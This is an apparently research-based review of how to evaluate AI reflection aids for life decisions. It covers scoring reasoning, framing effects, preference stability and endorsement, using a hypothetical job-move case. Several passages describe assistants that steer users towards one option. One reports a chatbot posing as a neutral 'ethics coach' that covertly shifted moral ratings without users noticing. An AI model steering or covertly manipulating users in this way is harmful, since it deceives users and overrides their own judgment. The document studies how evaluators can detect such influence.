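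Tarvirdians and colleagues had 128 people facing major life decisions write down their thoughts alone and then talk for at least ten turns with either Reflecti-Mate or an ordinary agent that kept no profile of their thoughts. Word-counting software scored what people wrote during the conversation. Reflecti-Mate's users used less cognitive language than the others (*d* = −0.51), more emotional language (*d* = 0.35) and somewhat more intuitive language (*d* = 0.24). They were also more likely to agree that the agent had helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut" (72% against 44%), but no more likely to agree that it had helped them elaborate (72% against 79%).

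The language result is hard to credit to better reflection, because Reflecti-Mate asks questions such as "What emotions come up when you think about making this decision?" People who answer that question will use emotional words. The agent also asks about past experiences, which people will describe with past-tense verbs, and the software counts those verbs as a sign of intuition. A fairer test would have been to ask everyone the same neutral question after the conversation and score the answers.

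Tarvirdians and colleagues also concluded that the ordinary agent pushed everyone towards the same cognitive style, while Reflecti-Mate preserved each person's own style. Cognitive language did rise with the ordinary agent, whatever style people started with, and didn't change significantly with Reflecti-Mate. But among people who began with the most emotional language, emotional language fell by the same amount with both agents (*d* = −1.14). Some of that fall was probably due to chance, since people chosen for unusually high scores tend to score closer to average the next time.

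In the later study of 62 people, Tarvirdians and colleagues examined whether uneven coverage is a problem. At 232 points where the agent would have changed the subject, it instead paused, described the pattern it had found and asked the user to explain it. The most common explanation, given in 27.6% of cases, was that the user had deliberately focused on what mattered most. In 19.8% of cases, users identified a habit of their own, such as rationalising bad feelings instead of facing them, and in 13.8% they named an emotion such as guilt. In one set of 19 moments that looked nearly identical to the agent, users gave eight kinds of explanation.

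When users chose what to discuss next, they picked the agent's preferred topic only 45.3% of the time, but in 74.4% of the cases where they kept talking, they moved away from the topic that had dominated. Pointing out the imbalance may have been enough to broaden the conversation, although there was no comparison group to confirm this.

Tarvirdians and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may be rationalisations. Still, an evaluator shouldn't treat equal attention to every consideration as a sign of good reasoning. Ruth may be right to spend five minutes thinking about the rent and fifty thinking about her family. The evaluator could show her the gap and ask whether it is deliberate, then count only gaps that she hadn't noticed or that she wanted to fill.

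### Scoring by language model

Training each coder takes two weeks, so researchers have long tried to automate the work. Conway, Conway and Houck found in *Validating Automated Integrative Complexity* that an older program, which looks for telltale words and phrases, could distinguish classic works of philosophy from ordinary people's writing, but these are easy to tell apart. *Finding uncommon ground* reports that the program reached a reliability of .72 on a standard document, compared with .85 for human scorers.

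Language models can do better, at least on some tasks. Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann (2024) had models look for intellectual humility, perspective-taking and similar qualities in 347 adults' reflections on a conflict at work, which is close to what Ruth's evaluator needs. The best models agreed closely with expert coders, with a median kappa of .80. But results depend heavily on the setup. In *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, GPT-4o scored school students' evaluations of scientific evidence with a kappa of .73 to .75 when it had a detailed rubric, scored examples and human oversight. When the researchers removed the context and the oversight, kappa fell to −.05, no better than chance.

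A model can also match human raters well on one judgment and poorly on another. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) compared a model with three people who rated how clearly users had stated their goals to an AI. The model's agreement with each person ranged from .44 to .74, while the people's agreement with one another ranged from .59 to .70. When a model judged essays, its agreement with human ratings was only .46, on a statistic that equals 1 when scores match exactly.

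A second model's agreement with the first is weak evidence that the first is right, because models can share the same mistakes. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) found that models agreed with one another more than they agreed with people in nearly every comparison. The thought-coverage study used four models to check a single human coder. Each model's kappa with the human was between .42 and .50, while the two models that agreed most with each other had a kappa of .58.

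For a sounder check, two trained people independently score a random sample of answers, perhaps 100 from each group, without knowing which group wrote them. The evaluator can then require the model's scores to match theirs almost as closely as their scores match each other, as the audit of the career agent did. Agreement should be checked separately for each group. If the model overrates polished prose by half a point, this will barely affect the comparison when both groups write alike, but it could account for the whole difference between them if the assistant's users have picked up its style.

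Human coders also have biases, and a model trained on their ratings can reproduce them. Karvetski and colleagues found that people's ratings of forecasters' explanations correlated .62 with a measure of length, though forecasts with longer explanations were no more accurate. On the same forecasts, the human ratings correlated .07 with accuracy, while a model's scores correlated .23. In a second set, the human ratings and the model's scores predicted the accuracy of single forecasts about equally well, so the model's advantage is not guaranteed.

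### How an assistant can raise the scores

An assistant can most easily improve someone's argument repertoire by giving them arguments. In *Supporting Perspective Acquisition and Opinion Formation on Societal Issues* (2026), people listed 254 opinions and discussion points before watching AI-generated rap battles about social issues, and 247 new ones afterwards. Among those who had understood the issues least, the total rose to 3.32 times the original. *ArguMentor* (2024), a study of a system that offers counter-perspectives, found that users at least doubled the number of claims they made while using it. They may have learned a lot, but people who repeated what they had just seen would have scored the same. The same doubt applies to the political discussions, because participants heard one another's reasons.

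Capping the score would limit the inflation. *How Different, or Different How?* (2026), a study of a dialogue system, scores written answers from 0 for a bare assertion to 3 for two or more distinct reasons. If an assistant supplied Ruth with ten reasons, the last eight would not raise the score. But Anil would still get full marks, so the evaluator should apply the cap to each side separately.

Users can also raise their complexity scores by borrowing the assistant's wording. Suedfeld and colleagues discuss a similar problem with speeches written for politicians and think it may be less serious than people fear. One study found that Canadian prime ministers' prepared speeches were no more complex than their spontaneous ones, perhaps because leaders reject drafts that don't sound like them. Ruth may be less selective about what she accepts from the assistant. If it writes that she is "weighing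 financial security against the texture of everyday family life", she can paste in that trade-off without ever having considered it.

Complexity scores rise with the number of words, but Suedfeld and colleagues found that length explains only a little of the variation. Length affects argument repertoire more, since someone who writes more has more room to give reasons. Setting the same word limit for everyone would help with both measures.

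A harder problem is that people can reason richly towards a choice they have already made. Ruth might decide in the first minute and spend the rest of the hour building a case for her choice, with a few objections included for show. The students in the job-choice experiment changed what they valued to suit the firm they were leaning towards, and would have had sincere reasons to offer. In the political research, people with larger argument repertoires were also more committed to their parties. Scoring the arguments people give for the opposing side helps a little, but someone can recite objections without letting them affect the decision. The evaluator could look for signs that the objections did affect it, such as Chloe's statement of what would change her mind, or a plan that Ruth altered because of something she realised.

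### Asking for reasons without the assistant

One remedy for borrowed reasons is to wait. Ruth writes down her reasons alone before the session. About a week later, without the assistant or the transcript, she writes them down again, for and against, and adds a sentence on why each one matters to her. Coders then trace each reason to where it first appeared:

| Reason Ruth gives a week later | First appeared in | Her explanation |
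|---|---|---|
| Better pay | her notes before the session | she could save for a deposit in three years |
| Losing weekday evenings with her sister | her own words in the session | they have eaten together every Thursday since college |
| Nobody to drive her father to hospital | the assistant's question | she has asked her sister, who can do only half the appointments |
| She has "outgrown her roots" | the assistant's summary | she can't say what it means for the decision |

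By a simple count, she has four reasons. She brought or produced two of them herself. She borrowed the one about her father but made it her own by checking it against her life, which is as good as having thought of it. People also get reasons from friends and novels. Only the last is a phrase she repeats from the assistant without having made it her own. The evaluator should report these groups separately and compare them with reasons from people who used a written form.

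The test has weaknesses. It partly measures memory, and Ruth may forget a consideration that shaped her decision. Coders must also read for meaning to catch paraphrases. Ruth might ask a chatbot to write her answer, so a phone call would be safer, as long as every group gets one. The test also wouldn't expose an assistant that asked her mostly about her career, because the reasons it drew out would all be her own. A shortage of reasons on the other side might be a sign of this, though.

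Evaluators can check the test before relying on it. They could give one group a printed list of good reasons and no chance to reflect. If that group scored as well on the test a week later as people who had thought hard about their decisions, the test would be measuring recall.

### When one reason is enough

Suppose Ruth says, "My father is dying, and I'm not leaving." She gives one reason for her view and none against it, and her complexity score is 1. Few people would say she needs to reason more. Some commitments work by ruling out other considerations, and a daughter who carefully weighed her father's last months against a pay rise might have misunderstood that commitment. Pressing people for more reasons can also do harm, since some experiments have found that listing reasons makes choices worse.

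Suedfeld and colleagues describe people raising or lowering the complexity of their reasoning to fit a situation, and ask whether some are better at it than others. If the right level of complexity depends on the situation, an assistant that pushed every user towards a score of 7 would make some of them worse at deciding.

Arguably, a simple reason is good only if the person knows what it overrides. Ruth can show this by answering one question about what she would be giving up. If she says "a lot of money, and probably the best job I'll ever be offered", her reason is still simple, but it is informed. If she doesn't know, the assistant may have something useful to ask her. An evaluator can therefore set a minimum, such as naming the main consideration against one's choice and saying why it doesn't outweigh the reason for it, and give no credit for anything beyond that. The forecasting results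 also suggest using a minimum, since the scores were better at identifying weak reasoning than at ranking strong reasoning.

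## Testing whether preferences survive irrelevant changes of wording and order

Even a well-reasoned preference may depend on how the question was asked. Suppose the assistant tells Ruth that nine in ten people who join the new employer are still there a year later, and she decides to go. If she would have stayed in her current job after hearing that one in ten leave within a year, the evaluator has two opposite answers and no reason to trust either. The facts are the same both times, so neither the jobs nor her values explain the difference. Framing invariance means giving the same answer when only the wording, order or another irrelevant feature changes.

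People often fail this test. They tend to prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 of 600 people to a gamble, but tend to prefer the gamble when the same certain result is described as 400 deaths. Defaults also affect choices, including in conversations with chatbots. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) reports that presenting one college job as the status quo raised the share of people choosing it from 53% to 70%. In a budgeting problem, the same change raised an option's share from 14% to 51%, but in a third problem it made no clear difference. Adding an irrelevant option can also change choices. If Ruth had a third offer, just like the new job but worse paid, the new job might look better to her.

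### Measuring the gap

The evaluator writes two equivalent descriptions of a choice and randomly assigns one to each person, separately within the aid group and the comparison group. Each person sees only one, because someone who saw both might repeat her first answer to seem consistent. The framing gap is the percentage who choose option A under the first description minus the percentage who choose it under the second. Results might look like this:

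| | Choose A, frame favouring A | Choose A, frame favouring B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Reflection aid | 62% | 50% | 12 points |
| Assistant that steers everyone to A | 90% | 90% | 0 points |

The reflection aid reduces the gap by 18 points, which suggests that its users rely less on the wording. But the steering assistant gets a perfect score, because people it has talked into A choose A however the evaluator words the question. An assistant that confused its users so much that they tossed a coin would also get a perfect score, because about 50% would choose A under either wording.

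The test needs a lot of people. With 100 in each of the four groups (two frames, each with and without the aid), the 95% margin of error on the 18-point reduction is about 19 points, so the aid might have had no effect. With 200 in each group, the margin falls to about 13 points.

An evaluator should also decide beforehand how small a gap must be to count as acceptable. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) accepted a gap only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. They mostly tested AI models instead of people, and their results show how a gap can shrink for the wrong reason. With no extra information, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option 100% of the time when the wording stressed gains and 38% of the time when it stressed losses. After it read four cards about the options, the figures were 100% and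 96%. But most of the cards counted against the risky option, so they gave the model a reason to choose the safe one under either wording.

### Inferring preferences from consistent choosers

The gap between people's choices under two wordings shows how many people the wording sways, but not what anyone prefers. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects*, show how to estimate the preferences of the people the wording doesn't sway, even though each person chooses only once.

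Their method starts with people who choose against the frame. If someone picks A when the wording favours B, she would presumably have picked A under the other wording too. Call the share choosing A under the frame that favours it *p₁*, and the share choosing A under the other frame *p₀*. Then *p₀* is the share who would choose A either way, and 1 − *p₁* is the share who would choose B either way. Among consistent choosers, the share who prefer A is

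$$\frac{p_0}{p_0 + (1 - p_1)}$$

This depends on four assumptions. The frame must not change which option is better for anyone. Assignment to frames must be unrelated to people's preferences, which randomisation ensures. People who would choose the same option under both frames must actually prefer it. The frame must push everyone it affects in the same direction, so nobody chooses A only when the wording favours B.

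Without the aid, 40% of people would choose A either way and 30% would choose B either way. That makes 70% consistent, of whom 57% prefer A. With the reflection aid, 88% are consistent and the share of them who prefer A is still 57%, so the aid has made people more consistent without shifting them towards either option. With the steering assistant, everyone appears consistent and 90% appear to prefer A.

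The steering assistant breaks the third assumption. As Goldin and Reck point out, the method fails when people make the same mistake under every frame, and a persuasive assistant can cause this. Comparing the results with those of the unaided group can reveal the problem. If the assumptions hold in the unaided group, the true share who prefer A is between 40% and 70%, well below the 90% found with the steering assistant. Without help, 30% of people would choose B under either frame, but only 10% choose B after talking to the steering assistant, so it has changed the choices of at least two-thirds of the people who consistently preferred B.

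The users may have had good reason to change their minds. If the assistant had told them that company B was about to close, 90% might be the right result, so the evaluator should check what the assistant said. Subtler steering could also go undetected. If an assistant produced 65% and 65%, there would be no gap and both results would fall within the range. Detecting the steering might require comparing assistants with different leanings.

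Goldin and Reck applied their method to a US company's pension plan. Among new employees, 49.1% participated when they had to sign up, and 85.9% participated when the company enrolled them unless they opted out. So 63.2% would have made the same choice either way, and 77.7% of those preferred to be in the plan.

The other employees are harder to assess because their choices followed the default. Groups that were less sensitive to the default also tended to like the plan more, so the employees swayed by the default may have liked the plan less. Different assumptions about these employees give estimates of 69%, 75% or 78% for the share of all employees who preferred to join. If some people react against the default, the data show only that at least 35% preferred to join. Someone evaluating a reflection aid faces the same difficulty, since the people swayed by wording may be those who most need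 help.

### Letting people revise inconsistent choices

Another approach is to show people their own inconsistent answers and ask what they think of them. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, did this with 596 Cornell students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The students saw the same investments in seven formats. When the format showed a gamble that led to a second gamble, 25% of students chose one particular option, compared with 43% when it showed only the final amounts and their overall probabilities.

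The researchers then showed each student pairs of their own choices that should have matched but didn't. The student could say that it made sense to choose differently or that the choices should match. Those who wanted them to match said which choice they preferred, but they could still change their minds and keep both answers or reverse both. The researchers also included placebo pairs, about half of the total, in which the student's choices already matched, to measure how often students changed an answer just because someone asked about it.

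Of the 275 students invited back two to four weeks later, 237 repeated the exercise. They revised 46.0% of inconsistent pairs to make them match, but changed only 1.9% of the placebos. Their inconsistency rate fell from 22.4% of the possible cases at the start to 8.4% at the end of the second session. The rate of circular preferences, in which they preferred one investment to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

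One kind of inconsistency didn't decline after students reconsidered their choices, with a rate of about 14% both before and after. Some students took a different amount of risk depending on whether they had given up a safe investment to reach that point. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that these students may have cared about what they had given up. An evaluator who treated every inconsistency as a mistake would have missed this possibility.

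It is less clear that the revised choices were closer to what the students wanted. Explaining their revisions, they said 45.7% of the time that they had made a mistake and 38.4% of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for consistency, but the second could equally mean that the exercise created a new preference, as Slovic's account of constructed preferences would predict.

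Students may also have been trying to please the researchers. The instructions said that a student had chosen one option in one question "but" the other in another, which hints at an error. Benjamin and colleagues now recommend "and" instead. More reassuringly, students' final choices in the two sessions agreed 72.2% of the time, compared with 68.1% for their initial choices. This suggests that they were moving towards the same preferences each time, though the improvement is small and measures agreement between sessions rather than between frames. Nobody checked whether the students later invested in line with their revised choices.

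Gentler methods may also help. Benjamin and colleagues describe one study in which writing down reasons eliminated the effect of "lives saved" versus "lives lost" wording, and another in which it only reduced the effect. In a third study, adding a clearly inferior option influenced people's first choices, but not the choices they had settled on 20 seconds later. People may overcome some framing effects that quickly without an aid, which is another reason to give both groups equal time.

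Researchers don't agree on how to tell mistakes from real preferences. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three methods, based on specific misconceptions, low confidence, and similar behaviour in problems with a right answer, and found that they classified different choices as mistakes. An evaluator should therefore report that users revised their choices without calling the revisions corrections.

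### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

The main objection to all these tests is that people can be consistent about something arbitrary. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The irrelevant number also influenced how much they would pay for a cordless trackball, yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard more than the trackball.

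In another experiment, 44 students heard three different but similarly unpleasant noises. After each one, the researchers asked whether they would hear it again for a certain sum, and then asked for the lowest sum they would accept. Some students were offered 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and others the reverse. By the third noise everyone had heard the same three offers, but the first offer still mattered more than the latest one. Students who had started with 90 cents wanted 63 cents, while those who had started with 10 cents wanted 45.

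Ariely and colleagues conclude that people may answer the first question of a given kind fairly arbitrarily, then keep their later answers consistent with it. Someone who remembered all her earlier choices might never contradict herself, but this wouldn't show that she knew what she wanted at the start.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Maniadis and co-authors pooled 53 studies of how irrelevant numbers affect prices and found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early studies. When researchers repeated one of the noise experiments, they found about half the original effect and couldn't rule out that there was no effect. But Data Colada, a blog about research methods, showed that the repeat was also too imprecise to rule out an effect much larger than the original.

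Ruth doesn't have to price a keyboard, and people's rankings were much steadier than their prices. But to choose between the cities, she has to decide how much extra pay would make up for living far from her family. If the assistant starts by asking whether she would move for a 10% rise, and she says yes, she may defend that answer for the rest of the hour. She would then pass a framing test at the end, because her preference would already have settled around the assistant's first question.

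An evaluator can test whether the first figure people hear affects their later answers by varying it randomly. If people who first hear 10% later say they would move for much less than people who first hear 40%, the aid hasn't removed the first figure's influence, however consistent their other answers are.

### When a frame carries information

These tests assume that the two frames are equivalent. Goldin and Reck give the example of someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. The season changes what she wants, so it isn't a frame, and an aid that made her choose the same thing all year would harm her.

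Defaults are less clearly irrelevant, because people may take them as advice. If Ruth's present employer renews contracts automatically, she may reasonably infer that most people stay. In the pension study, employees could have assumed that the company had enrolled them because joining was wise. Goldin and Reck doubt this, because employees who weren't enrolled automatically might then have moved their contributions to the new default rate, and they didn't.

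Different figures from the same data can lead people to different choices. Stovring, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2008), in *Communicating effectiveness of intervention for chronic diseases*, asked 1,169 Danes to imagine that a doctor had offered them a drug to prevent heart attacks. Each person first received one of four descriptions of its benefit. Of those told the percentage by which it cut their risk, 73% would take it, compared with 56% of those told how many months it would delay a heart attack on average. After everyone had seen all four descriptions and a picture, the share who would take it ranged only from 64% to 67% across the groups.

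The gap therefore fell from 17 points to 3, and the final figures lay between the two original extremes, as one would hope with a good aid. However, the descriptions weren't fully equivalent. An average delay suggests that everyone gains a little, whereas fewer heart attacks suggests that a few people gain a lot, and the data can't show which is true. Someone who cares about this difference could reasonably answer differently depending on the description.

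Before the trial, an evaluator can show both wordings to a separate group and ask whether they learn anything from one that they don't learn from the other. The evaluator can also make the irrelevance obvious, as Ariely and colleagues did by using people's own social security numbers. If the evaluator tells Ruth that a coin toss decided which city came first on the page, she has no reason to take the order as a recommendation.

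### The order of questions in a conversation

Unlike a leaflet, a conversational aid makes new choices about wording and order at every turn. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), for example, trains a model to ask general questions before specific ones. That order may be sensible, but the designers or the training process chose it, and it could affect the result. In one of the noise experiments by Ariely and colleagues, people who priced a short noise first wanted an average of $5.56 to hear a five-minute noise, while people who priced a long noise first wanted $3.65.

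The evaluator can test for framing effects by varying the order of the assistant's questions. Half of the users answer questions about work before questions about family, and the other half answer them in the reverse order. A written form with the same two orders serves as a comparison. If 65% of the people who start with work accept their job offers, against 45% of those who start with family, the order of the assistant's questions changes the acceptance rate by 20 percentage points, even if every question was fair.

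A gap between two question orders is harder to interpret than a gap between two wordings, because each answer shapes what the assistant asks next. If Ruth starts by talking about her family, she may remember to ask her sister about the hospital appointments and learn something she would otherwise have missed. Her choice would then differ because she knew more. To separate the effect of order from the effect of new information, the evaluator should make sure both versions cover the same topics before anyone decides, and check the transcripts for facts that came up in only one.

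The way users frame a decision may also affect the assistant's advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI models descriptions of high-stakes decisions, including career choices, that stated the same odds as either a chance of success or a chance of failure. The wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases. Most often in these cases, the models were uncertain when given the chance of success and said no when given the chance of failure. They rarely switched between yes and no. In a smaller test, putting the probabilities into a standard form reduced the rate of changes from 34.2% to 6.7%.

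If Ruth is already gloomy and types that there is a 40% chance she will hate the new city, the assistant may make her gloomier. An evaluator can test this by randomly varying how people first describe the odds. The final question should use wording the assistant hasn't seen, because a developer could train it to counter the effects of a few well-known phrasings and leave users just as easily swayed by others.

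An assistant could also use the technique from the Cornell experiment. It might tell Ruth that she leaned towards going when they discussed what she would gain and towards staying when they discussed what she would miss, then ask whether she wants to change either answer. She should be free to say no, because she may have meant both.

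## Asking again later: stability and endorsement

An evaluator can go back to Ruth weeks after the session. Asking her the same question again measures preference stability, which is whether she gives the same answer. Asking what she now thinks of her preference, or of how she formed it, measures later endorsement. Both measures leave the judgment to Ruth, and both have the same weakness, which is that the assistant may have changed how she judges.

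### Telling real change from noise

People rarely give the same score twice, even if their views haven't changed. Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the scores that the same people give on two occasions, close enough together that nobody has had much reason to change their views. An evaluator can use it to work out how much one person's score must change before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

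Suppose Ruth marks her preference on a scale from 0 (certainly stay) to 100 (certainly move). Scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 20, and the reliability is .81. The typical error in a single score is 20 × √(1 − .81), or about 8.7 points. A difference between two scores contains two such errors, which makes its typical error √2 times as large, or about 12.3. Chance alone would keep 95% of differences within 1.96 times that figure:

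$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 20\sqrt{1 - .81} \approx 24$$

If Ruth marks 70 after the session and 50 two weeks later, the 20-point drop is below the threshold and could be noise, even though she seems to have gone from wanting to move to not knowing. With a reliability of .90, the threshold would be about 17.5, and the same drop would count as a reliable change.

Averages are much steadier, because individual errors mostly cancel out. In a group of 100 people, measurement error adds only about 1.2 points of uncertainty to the average change. An evaluator can therefore detect a small difference between groups without knowing which individuals changed.

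The reliability figure should come from a separate group who answer twice within a few days. If the evaluator uses the correlation over six months of the trial instead, real changes of mind will lower the figure, which raises the threshold for counting a change as real and hides those changes. A correlation also misses any shift that everyone shares. An assistant that moved all its users 15 points towards accepting their job offers could leave the correlation at 1.

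Some ways of asking are more reliable than others. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* compares two ways of asking people about their life values, which hardly change within minutes. People answered more consistently when they picked the most and least important values from small sets than when they ranked the values.

### How much preferences usually move

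Health economists have asked people the same questions over much longer periods. In *Stability of Willingness to Pay*, van der Pol, Watson and Boyers (2024) asked 909 British dental patients four times over three years how much they would pay to have their teeth cleaned. The average stayed at about £20 because individual rises and falls cancelled out. Only 15.6% of patients chose the same amount every time from a card with ten options, and 27.3% gave answers at least three steps apart.

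Yes-or-no answers look steadier than amounts, but sometimes this is because nearly everyone gives the same answer. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, 47 of 48 people gave the same answer both times when asked whether they would want a test, but only 14 of 42 named the same sum of money. Nearly everyone wanted the test, so the yes-or-no answers had little room to change.

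Stability also depends on what the preference is about. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. Their views on the importance of comfort were stable in 86% of cases, but those on the importance of extending life were stable in only 61%. There is therefore no general standard of stability that Ruth's answers should meet, which is one more reason to follow up a comparison group.

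Every group needs the same number of follow-ups, because people who are asked more often have more chances to be counted as changing. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies, and in ten of them at least half of the patients changed their wishes. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each extra round of questions. Noise alone would produce the same pattern, since the review counted anyone who changed at least once, though the reviewers take it as a sign of how changeable such wishes are. If people had a 10% chance of giving a different answer by mistake each time researchers asked again, 10% would appear to change after one repeat and 41% after five.

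### Do considered preferences last longer?

The argument for using stability as a measure of reflection is that someone who has already thought about what she would give up is less likely to be surprised by it later. If Ruth has pictured her Thursdays without her sister, the first lonely one shouldn't change her mind.

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, found some support for this with 84 students and a set of unpleasant noises. The noises differed in loudness, length and the number of points they earned, which the students could exchange for money. Some students only read about the noises, and others listened to them. A third group chose between pairs in which one noise was clearly better, while a fourth made real trade-offs, such as accepting a louder noise for more points. When all four groups later compared new noises, preferences settled fastest among those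 who had faced real trade-offs.

Evidence from more serious decisions is less encouraging. In some of the studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients received help with thinking about and discussing their future care, which is fairly close to what a reflection aid does. Patients in those studies changed their wishes somewhat more often than patients in the others, though the difference could be due to chance. The randomised trials that examined the question found no significant effect. Perhaps the help made some people surer and gave others second thoughts.

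Even if reflection makes preferences last, they can also last for other reasons. Someone who refuses to discuss a subject can have very stable opinions about it, and Ruth might stay in her job for another ten years out of habit. Hoeffler and Ariely also found that simply making and repeating choices made preferences more stable, so an assistant that pressed Ruth to commit might improve her stability score without helping her think. Stability also doesn't show that a measure is accurate. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, in *Meta-Analyses of the Temporal Stability and Convergent Validity of Risk Preference Measures*, found that people's descriptions of their own risk-taking were more stable over time than their behaviour in tests, but the measures agreed poorly with one another.

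Some preferences ought to change. If Ruth learns that the new employer is about to close the office, she should want the job less. An evaluator can allow for this by asking people who changed their minds what happened in between, and reporting changes that follow new information separately from unexplained ones. Whether Ruth has already acted also matters, because once she has sold her flat and moved, a steady preference for the new city is weak evidence about the earlier conversation.

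### A five-minute chat, two weeks later

Views that an assistant has induced can be stable too. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate eight scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each scenario, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to shift the rating without saying so. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5, for strictness if below 5, and in a random direction if it was 5. For the other four, a neutral chatbot discussed something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

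Participants rated each scenario again straight after the chat, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later:

| | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

An evaluator who first measured people's judgments at the end of the chat would have seen only the last two columns and concluded that the judgments were stable. To see that the chatbot had changed those judgments, the evaluator would also have needed a measurement from before the conversation and a comparison group.

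The persuasive chatbot would also have been hard to recognise. Its instructions described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach" with a neutral position, which should ask about people's reasons, offer comparisons and end each turn with a question, much as a reflection aid might. Participants found it about as likeable and convincing as the neutral chatbot. Teng and colleagues infer that people didn't notice the influence, although these ratings are only indirect evidence.

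The immediate shift is better established than the lasting one. The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way by themselves. Teng and colleagues therefore looked at scenarios from the unrelated chats that had also started high or low. Those ratings hadn't changed significantly straight after the chat, which suggests that the chatbot caused the immediate shift. But by the two-week follow-up the high ones had also fallen significantly, so part of the lasting move towards leniency would probably have happened anyway. The last two columns of the table don't differ significantly, although the paper describes the effects as growing over the two weeks.

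Other influences fade much sooner. In the value-priorities experiment in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, the shift had largely disappeared by the next task. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* cites one study in which newly constructed preferences faded within minutes and another in which they lasted for years. A retest can therefore detect some induced preferences, but a preference that passes isn't necessarily Ruth's own.

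### Three things Ruth might approve of

Asking Ruth later whether she endorses her decision seems to address this problem, because she has to give a judgment as well as repeat her answer. But "Are you happy with your decision?" is too vague. Suppose she took the job eight months ago and now says yes. She might approve of the choice, meaning she would accept the offer again. She might approve of the new preference, meaning she is glad that she now puts interesting work ahead of living near her family. Or she might approve of the way she formed that preference, including what the assistant did.

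A user's views of how a decision turned out, of her current preferences and of how she made the decision can easily differ. Ruth may love the new job but feel uneasy about how little she minds missing her sister. She may also reread the transcript and be annoyed that the assistant kept returning to the salary. Or the company may have collapsed in her third month, and she may wish she had stayed but still think she decided sensibly.

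Regret scales mostly concern the choice, and Ruth's answers about her choice will depend heavily on how the move turned out. Her view of the process is better evidence about the assistant. She should have the transcript in front of her when she gives that view, because after eight months she will remember very little of an hour's chat.

### Liking what one has

Ruth might approve of whichever life she ended up with. An adaptive preference is one that a person has adjusted to fit what is available, as when the fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. If Ruth turns the offer down, she may be telling friends by spring that she never liked that city. If she goes, she may come to care about its strengths.

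A user may not notice that her preferences have changed. People whose wishes about medical treatment change over the years often believe they always wanted what they want now. Similarly, a user who wrongly thinks she has always put her career first can't say whether she approves of the change.

Self-justification has a similar effect, but it is hard to demonstrate. In the usual experiment, people rate some items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate them all again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's to fall, as if people were defending their choice. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* reviews a serious flaw in this design. Ratings are imprecise, so someone who gives two items a 7 may already like one slightly better, and her choice reveals which. Her second ratings could then favor the chosen item even if choosing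 had changed nothing.

Researchers can avoid the flaw by making sure the choice can't reflect a preference. In one experiment in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, 22 people made choices that were really random between faces they had liked equally. They then rated the chosen faces more highly than before, so some of the effect seems to come from choosing.

Random assignment helps with both problems. If people adapt to their decisions equally whether they used the assistant or a written form, approval will be inflated equally in both groups, and the difference between them will still be informative. The comparison fails if the assistant makes people commit sooner or more firmly, because its users will then have more reason to justify their decisions.

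### Defending choices nobody made

Ruth's explanation of her choice may be sincere and still be wrong. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman they found more attractive. For three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed the switch immediately in only 13% of 354 cases, and in no more than 26% including cases reported later. In the rest, they generally explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected, sometimes citing features that only that face had. Raters judged these explanations to be as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Johansson and colleagues called this effect choice blindness.

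The effect extends to moral opinions as well as to choices between faces, which are trivial compared with moving city. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a trick clipboard to reverse two of the statements that each of 160 people had just rated, on subjects such as government surveillance. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said. Those who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing the reversals.

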